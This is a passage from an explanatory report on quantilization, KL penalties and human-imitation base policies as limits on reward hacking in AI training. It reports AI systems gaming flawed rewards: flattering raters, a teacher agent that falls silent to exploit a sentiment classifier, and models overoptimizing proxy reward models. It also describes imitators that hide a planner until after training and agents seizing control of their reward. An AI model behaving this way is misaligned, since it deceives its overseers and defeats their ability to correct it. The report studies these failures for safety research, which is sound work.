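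The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates. For the bound to hold through longer training, the mistaken answers must start out exponentially rarer. In the simplest version of the bound, they must start out about 22,000 times rarer for each extra unit of training time. The result explains why training may be slow to discover an exotic exploit, but it doesn't imply that training never will.

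The same mechanism favors common behavior. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on answers with a mediocre reward if those answers start out more likely than better ones. A model could therefore learn to give a familiar compliment that earns a decent score before it learns to write a rarer answer that scores higher.

Flattery and persuasion are ordinary human behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that people flatter in one reply out of twenty and the rater always prefers flattery. Best-of-16 then flatters 56% of the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer flatters every time. A human-likeness constraint rules out what people never do, but it can let something that a minority of people do become the norm. This limitation is especially serious for approval hacking, because people have a lot of practice at impressing and misleading each other.

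Choosing among options can mislead an overseer even when every option is innocuous. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a small neural network, the judge, classifies an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares. The judge learned from randomly chosen squares. An agent then proposes a class and chooses which four squares to reveal, with the goal of making the judge as confident as possible in that class. The experimenters used a quantilizer to control how hard the agent searched, from random selection up to a full search.

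As the search intensified, the agent's own answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%. Every choice of squares was a real piece of the image and was as likely as any other under random selection. Helpful evidence was also available. When the squares were chosen to support the answer of a strong classifier that saw the whole image, the judge was almost as accurate as that classifier. The experiment is only an analogy, since its base policy is random selection and not human behavior, but it shows how selecting for a judge's confidence can reduce accuracy without any strange actions.

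### Ordinary steps, extraordinary plans

So far each answer has stood alone. The arithmetic changes when an AI sends a whole series of messages.

Suppose one human message in ten nudges the user toward a certain opinion, and the overseer rates those messages highest. If developers apply a 0.1-quantilizer to each message separately, every message will be a nudge. If people's messages are independent, the chance of a person sending 20 nudges in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. The quantilizer will always send 20 in a row, though it never makes any one message more than 10 times as likely as it would be from a person. If developers instead apply a 0.1-quantilizer to entire 20-message conversations, the chance of 20 nudges is at most 1 in 10¹⁹.

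Taylor recognized this weakness, and MIRI noted in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing among whole conversations keeps the limit from weakening with each message, but it makes the AI less useful, because a system restricted to the best tenth of human conversations can't also choose every message from the best tenth of messages.

KL limits have the same problem, because divergence adds up from step to step. An average of 0.05 nats per token totals 25 nats over a 500-token reply, which is enough to guarantee a reply that people would write about once in 72 billion tries. The 3.82 nats needed to raise the probability of "Sydney" from 1% to 90% come to less than 0.01 nats per token in a reply of that length, so a developer watching the per-token average might not notice the change.

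A hard cap on how unlikely each token can be would be stricter than a limit on the average. It could stop the "Sydney" shift, because most of the improbability falls on the one or two tokens that name the city. But it wouldn't stop a change of tone or emphasis spread across the whole reply.

A limit on the total departure from human behavior is better, but it works well only if people's actions are fairly independent of each other. If everyone in a population flatters at random in 1% of replies, an AI that flatters in 100 replies in a row departs from their behavior by 100 · ln 100, or about 461 nats. If instead one person in 100 flatters constantly and the others never do, 1% of all replies are still flattering, but the same behavior by the AI departs by only ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. All of that departure comes from the first reply. After it, a perfect imitator would also predict flattery,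 because anyone in this population who flatters once always does.

People are usually only partly consistent, but many kinds of manipulation are habits of particular people, such as con artists, propagandists and devoted yes-men. Once an AI has started to act like one of them, continuing throughout a conversation may use little more of its KL budget. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent. It used much of its KL budget on its first few empty replies, and later ones used little.

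### When quantilizing is worth the risk

Multiplying people's mistakes by 10 may be acceptable if it also makes the AI much better at its task. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when this trade-off is acceptable. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the AI can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. The AI also has human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the people in them lose at most k in implicit reward on average, because designers may forget to mention some kinds of failure, but their demonstrations shouldn't contain many of them.

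If actions can be much worse than they look but never better, a q-quantilizer has an expected true value of at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its average explicit reward. Taylor had proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee in this case.

Suppose the rater's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each "Sydney" answer does 2 points of damage that the rater doesn't see. Since 1% of human answers are "Sydney," k is 0.02. Pure imitation has a value of 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. A 0.2-quantilizer averages 0.9 on the rater's scale and loses 0.1 to hidden damage, for a value of 0.80. The value falls to 0.75 with q = 0.1 and to about −1 with q = 0.01. If each "Sydney" answer did 100 points of damage instead, any selection would be worse than imitation.

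Quantilizing helps when some fairly common human actions score well above average and the hidden harm is modest. In approval hacking, k is the rate at which people fool the overseer multiplied by the harm this causes, so common but mildly harmful deception can use up as much of the allowed harm as a rare disaster.

Carey also considers the case where actions can be better than they look. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or outright optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee. The demonstrations might be harmless on average only because some low-scoring actions have hidden benefits that make up for the damage done by others, and a quantilizer discards low-scoring actions. For example, the answer "I think it may be Canberra, but I'm not certain" prompts the user to check but gets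 a poor rating from them.

In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey argues that the case without limits is the right model for fully general, autonomous work, where actions can have enormous downstream effects. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks only if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, the reward and the demonstrations together convey everything important, and the AI doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer. Carey leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

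Carey's 2019 experiments used three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on how long it kept going and how far it traveled. In another, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, though its intended goal was to reach the finish line quickly. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic Carey treated as cheating. The quantilizers learned from only the best-rated human attempts. Carey compared them with systems that imitated all the attempts and systems that optimized the flawed reward.

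The optimizers gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. Neural networks learned approximate quantilizers from a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, so the results test the method as people might use it more than the theorem.

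### A few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just optimizers with very little output. Limiting an AI's output is an older safety idea that many researchers consider inadequate, so if the two are equivalent, quantilizers should be inadequate too.

A quantilizer and an optimizer with limited output can roughly match each other. A perfect optimizer that can write only n bits has about 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible messages. If the base distribution picks among them at random, the best one has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so a quantilizer with q of about that size would do at least as well. Conversely, in a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries almost certainly include one. Writing down its number takes about n bits, so an optimizer with slightly more than n bits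 can match a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ. By this measure, a 0.1-quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with about 3.3 bits of output, and a 0.01-quantilizer to one with about 6.6.

The equivalence is sound, but how worrying it is depends on the base distribution. If the base is random computer code or random movements of a robot's motors, nearly all of it is useless, so getting anything done requires an extremely small q. That means many bits of choice, which can specify a harmful plan. If the base is human behavior, a few bits only choose among things people would do anyway. Suppose people operating a robot by joystick manage to make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that copies them has 2 bits of choice, which is enough to succeed reliably but far too few to describe a plan that none of the operators would have thought of.

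However, a few bits can be enough for approval hacking. Choosing the most misleading of 100 human answers takes 6.6 bits, and an AI that makes such a choice for each reply soon accumulates hundreds of bits.

The best argument for these limits is that they help prevent harms that people almost never cause. If one human action in a billion would be catastrophic, a 0.01-quantilizer takes such an action at most once in 10 million tries, while an unrestricted optimizer might take it every time. Whether once in 10 million is acceptable depends on how often people use the system. Over a billion uses, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as 100, compared with 1 if people had acted instead.

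Best-of-100 provides the same protection, but a KL budget doesn't. The 3.82 nats that move "Sydney" from 1% to 90% could also raise a one-in-a-billion action to about 21%, if it scored far enough above everything else. Kwa and colleagues show that raising an action from a tiny probability p to a larger but still small probability α uses about α · ln(α/p) nats. If a flaw in the reward gave 10,000 extra points to an answer that people give once in a million times, giving it once in a thousand times would add about 10 points to the average score and use less than 0.01 nats.

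Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and doing no better work than it does. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the base policy, improves the work. They examined reward models that appeared to be light-tailed, but doubted that real errors are unrelated to quality.

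Limiting the range of the reward closes this gap. If the best and worst possible rewards differ by R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β never makes any action more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the original policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, which is stricter than the factor of 10 allowed by a 0.1-quantilizer. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000, which may still be tolerable for something people do once in a trillion times but gives no protection against flattery, which is already common.

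## Why a learned imitation of people is a weaker guard than people

So far this report has treated the base policy as a perfect copy of people. A real base policy is a model trained on a finite record of human behavior, and it gives some probability to acts that no person would commit. These probabilities rarely matter when developers only sample from the model, but they can matter a great deal when developers train it to earn a reward.

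### Why imitation alone may be safe

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has defended pure imitation and also explained how optimization can undermine it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which he wrote with Hutter, addresses the most extreme danger, an AI that takes control of the world and lets humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that did both would be easy to tell from a human, whereas training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from one.

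Christiano relied on the same point when he expected Eva to catch a catastrophic action. Cohen and Hutter don't need a separate judge, because training an imitator to predict people already penalizes it for predicting actions they don't take.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that something inside an imitator could take over. In one, Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis must still specify which human behavior the beings chose to broadcast, so a hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply.

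Another worry is that an imitator might contain a planner that copies people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the planner would only approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive.

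The researcher David Krueger objected that an imitator might learn to achieve a goal as well as possible rather than as a person would, because the first is often the simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter respond that a model has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be oddly complicated.

These replies make it plausible that a good imitator, left to itself, would almost never do something monstrous. That is enough protection only if nothing is searching for the rare cases where it would. The replies give no similar reason to expect that it would rarely flatter, because flattery is ordinary human behavior.

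### Close to the model, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between heads and tails. Suppose a person always chooses tails, and an imitator chooses heads 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks very accurate. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes chooses heads, which the person never does. This happens whenever the imitator's chance of choosing heads is above zero, however small it is.

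An optimizer can also enlarge the imitator's error. Suppose a person never chooses heads, but the imitator gives heads a 1% chance. As in the "Sydney" example, a limit of 4 nats on divergence from the imitator would still let an AI choose heads 90% of the time.

Ordinary training doesn't remove the error because it mainly rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did. An imitator that gives heads 1% still gives tails 99%, so training penalizes it very little. This keeps the person close to the imitator, but developers who use a KL penalty need the trained policy to be close to the person, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

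Careful prediction can also leave that 1%. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian formula for predicting repeated events, someone who has seen 98 tails and no heads should expect heads next with probability 1/100. No finite number of tails brings that probability to zero. More data does increase an optimizer's penalty for guaranteeing heads, but slowly, from 4.6 nats after 98 tails to 13.8 nats after a million. In an unfamiliar situation, even that slow improvement can disappear.

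### The theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs then gain or lose weight depending on how well they predict, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

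Their main theorem applies when something happens for the first time in the AI's history and a short program can recognize it. From that moment, there is a policy that earns almost the highest possible reward and still has a limited total KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a number that fixes how much reward to aim for. It doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. The proof goes as follows:

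1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write a second version that behaves identically until the new event, then searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it.
2. The changes add some number of bits, Δ, to the program. The second version therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. Until the event happens, both versions make the same predictions. No amount of earlier data can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
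4. Every program has a second version like this. When the event happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the prediction that people will now start maximizing the reward.
5. The imitator thus gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The ratio inside the KL formula never exceeds 2^Δ, so the divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

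The second versions are the kind of cumbersome explanation that Cohen and Hutter dismissed in their reply to Krueger. There is no contradiction, because a cumbersome explanation is unlikely but still possible. If Δ were 20, an imitator acting alone might switch to maximizing reward about once in a million such events. An optimizer could make the switch certain with a total divergence from the imitator of only 13.9 nats over the rest of its lifetime.

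A realistic Δ could be far larger than 20, since the added code has to include a search for good policies. But even a Δ of 1,000 bits is only 693 nats, and an AI with an average budget of 0.05 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 14,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore most worrying for long-running agents, and much less so for a chatbot that writes one short reply under a tight cap.

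More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. But an event can be as simple as the arrival of a certain time step, and some later time step is always a huge round number with a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also imitate people faithfully until something new happens, and save its KL budget for that moment.

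Cohen and colleagues assume that a policy with nearly maximal reward does harm, which the theorem doesn't prove. They base this assumption on other work on badly specified rewards, and they most fear an agent that seizes control of its own reward. The assumption is reasonable for systems that learn from approval, because the highest ratings may go to behavior whose faults the overseer misses.

### The teacher who stopped talking

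To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was the language model Mixtral in its original text-predicting form. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent tried to maximize the total score over a 256-token conversation.

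The researchers first tried the usual penalty, which applies a fixed weight to divergence on each token, but they had trouble choosing the weight. A low weight stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high weight kept it from learning anything. They switched to a hard cap on divergence of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and raised it gradually during training.

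The agents became more silent because an empty reply from the student scored 0.5 and many empty exchanges fit into one conversation. The agent limited to 20 nats learned to say nothing, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The agent limited to 10 nats couldn't switch spacing or guarantee silence within that limit, but it used nearly all of its 10 nats to make silence more common.

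Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

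The agent taught worse the more freely it could pursue the reward. The language model judging the teaching can make mistakes, but the gaps are wide, and ignoring a student is clearly bad teaching.

It is less certain that the agents did something people wouldn't do. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was closer to Mixtral than to the people whose writing Mixtral learned from. But their estimate is an educated guess, since they didn't count such conversations in the training data.

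The agents were also retrained on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though halving the budget per token might be expected to make the teacher more human. The agent uses most of its budget when it first falls silent, so a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit from staying silent.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the proof, the optimizer's behavior is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction, whereas the silence seen in the experiment is simple whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to produce the full failure. They also concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction. They cite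 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalize well because they share its bias toward short programs.

The teacher also exploited a classifier rather than a person, so the result is less direct evidence about flattery or false persuasion, though the same pattern could apply to them.

In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The commenter suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole. Such a check might have caught the silent teacher. Each new empty reply looks unsurprising after several others, but "the teacher ignored everything the student said" would be a strange summary of a lesson. The commenter cautioned that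 somebody would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The new imitator is designed to underestimate how likely people are to take any given action.

The imitator ranks its models of the person by their current weight. It keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action. Unless the kept models all give the same probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability.

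Suppose three candidate models remain. They assign "Sydney" probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, and assign the remaining probability to "Canberra." The imitator never says "Sydney," says "Canberra" 98% of the time, and asks for help the other 2%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and occasionally say "Sydney," an error that an optimizer could amplify.

A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it keeps. If the true model of the person is among them, that probability can't be higher than the true one. KL divergence divides by the base policy's probabilities, so lowering them can only increase it. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the person, and if the person never does something, a policy with a finite KL budget never does it either.

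The true model might be dropped from consideration by bad luck. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of this ever happening is at most α divided by the true model's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million and developers will accept a 1% risk, α has to be no more than one in 100 million.

A cautious imitator could be useless if it asked about everything. The three researchers prove that it must ask less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking, summed over an infinite lifetime, have a finite expected total. But their upper limit on that total exceeds 10³¹ with the numbers above and just two possible actions.

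Their toy example went much better. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if it became clear that the choices didn't follow their preferences. It started with about half a million models of the human agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Real work would be harder, because most steps in the example required no recommendation and one of the models was guaranteed to match the human agent.

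Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Ordinary training produces one network, not a ranking of every plausible account of how people behave. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but networks that learn from the same data in similar ways may make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues say such an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

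Even unlimited computing power would leave two problems. The guarantee requires one of the models to describe the person exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. Developers must also choose α without knowing how much weight the true model started with.

An AI trained against this imitator must be able to decline to act, because the plausible models might disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero. Developers could give no reward for unfinished tasks, so that the AI acts whenever its budget allows, and have people available to take over when it declines.

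The safeguard may also exclude much of what people want from an AI. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits superhuman ability and aim for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe. Another commenter argued that people can recognize good results more widely than they can recognize normal behavior. For example, they would rate a cure for malaria highly even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. But relying on such ratings brings back the problem the human-likeness constraint was supposed to solve, because an AI could get a high rating for something that only looks like a cure.

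Even if the remedy worked perfectly, it would only restore the protection that comes from using real people as the base policy, and the AI could still flatter and bluff its overseer.

### Later work on caution

Other researchers have since shown that an agent can ask for help and still learn efficiently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies environments where some mistakes are permanent. The agent consults a mentor and applies what it learns to similar situations. The number of questions it asks and its total shortfall in performance both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so both become negligible per step. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator whose environment behaves differently after training, and lets it stop where its demonstrations give too little information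 about what to do.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is the closest successor, but it drops imitation as the base policy. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts falls to −1 or below.

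The safety proof uses the earlier theorem's reasoning to show how an agent can be made cautious. An open-minded predictor must assign some probability to people starting to maximize reward after a simple, unprecedented event, and an optimizer can exploit this. The predictor must also assign some probability to such an event bringing a reward of −L forever. If L is large enough, that possibility keeps the agent from ever causing the event before a mentor does. The necessary L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description.

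The method is also impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed to see whether it can be both safe and useful. It blocks good new behavior along with bad, and the agent might build a successor without the constraint. It would help most against exploits that no mentor has used, such as tampering with the rating system. It would do little against flattery, because human mentors flatter people and the guarantee weakens as precedents accumulate.

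Pessimism can also apply to outcomes instead of people. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) starts from a set of plausible theories about the world that very probably includes the true one. The real chance that an action causes harm is then very probably no higher than the highest chance given by any theory in the set. To use this bound against approval hacking, developers would have to define misleading someone as a harm and have theories that could be used to recognize it.

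A more practical option is to make the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to stop overrating unfamiliar replies, then used it to train language models with and without a KL penalty. The version trained without the penalty did better when compared with human responses. With an ordinary reward model, the version trained with the penalty did much better. This suggests that a KL penalty partly compensates for a reward model's overconfidence. But a pessimistic reward model corrects only its own errors in predicting the raters. If raters reliably prefer "Sydney," it can predict that preference with confidence, so its pessimism wouldn't lower the answer's score.

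## Training against a flawed reward model under a KL penalty

Because RLHF optimizes a reward model's score, the language model can learn to exploit mistakes that no human rater would make. Researchers introduced the KL penalty partly to limit this. Testing how well it works requires a better measure of quality than the reward model, such as fresh human ratings or a much larger reward model.

### Where the penalty came from

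In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write text that people liked. They used RLHF with a KL penalty, and labelers chose the best of four texts at a time. The researchers took the idea of a KL constraint from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on music and dialogue.

The penalty kept GPT-2's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on, where the reward model's predictions were more reliable. In two of the tasks, GPT-2 had to continue a book passage in a happy or a vivid style. Labelers judged the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier without the penalty, it wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily!" When they trained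 GPT-2 with the penalty and 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness.

A bug in one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments showed that the KL penalty protects fluency but little else. The bug reversed the reward, while the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output." Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

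Their summarization models had a subtler problem. After training on 60,000 comparisons, GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the source, which beat the trained model 60% to 40% on news and 55% to 45% on Reddit.

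Copying made the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found that 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 of each from the original GPT-2. But that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers suspected that some labelers were looking for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy, and concluded that the labelers weren't evaluating the kind of quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

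A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this copying, because the original GPT-2 already copied sometimes. It began 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and training raised that to 77.6%. By itself, that increase requires only about 1.25 nats of KL divergence.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the problem cheaper to measure by replacing the human raters with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

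The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. This is overoptimization, which means pushing a flawed score so far that the quality it was meant to track declines. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

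Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and return to its starting level at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

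The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given divergence didn't measurably improve. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping it early. But the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so a developer who could see only that score might have thought the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

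Stopping early is worthwhile if quality is about to collapse, but developers have to know when to stop. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data the proxy learned from, so it may keep rewarding length well after extra text has stopped helping. If the proxy's score were just true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high score would waste some effort on noise, but quality would keep rising.

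Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, while aiming for the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

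These experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model it learned from. If the gold model had preferred a confident "Sydney" to a hesitant "Canberra," the experiments would have counted "Sydney" as the better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

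### When enormous errors are not rare enough

Gao and colleagues' curves show a gradual decline, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's theorem on heavy-tailed errors describes a more complete failure, in which reward becomes very high while the policy barely changes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

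The proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers earns at least t points, so together they add at least about c points to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. When the score distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

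Suppose c is 10 and the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, and making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 times requires about 0.0003 nats. Either change adds at least 10 points to the average. If the chance of scoring above t were instead e^(−t), a light-tailed distribution, each change would require about 10 nats.

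The work doesn't get better, because the model gives its ordinary answers almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence approaches zero can't do better work than the base policy in the limit. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They think the danger is greater when developers hold divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. Once the reward is large, a model that can't diverge any further may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

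When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise average quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. A variation on one of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows why independence matters. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all of the very highest scores still go to middling answers with large errors in their favor, so no amount of selection can raise average quality more than one standard deviation above where it started.

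Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Their search for high-scoring strings also found no enormous rewards, but it could have missed some because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

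If reward models are usually light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely happened because error and quality are related, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked so far.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward, but this may create a new error. An AI trading stocks under a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

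### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely training makes an answer, so it rises slowly as answers get rarer. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ( π(x) / π₀(x) − 1 ).

Raising the probability of "Sydney" from 1% to 90% gives a chi-squared divergence of 80 and a KL divergence of 3.82 nats. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 90% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 810,000 and a KL divergence of 12.1 nats. The penalty for the rarer answer is therefore about 10,000 times as large under chi-squared, but only about three times as large under KL.

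Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. They assume that the reward has some positive correlation r with true quality across the base policy's behavior. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

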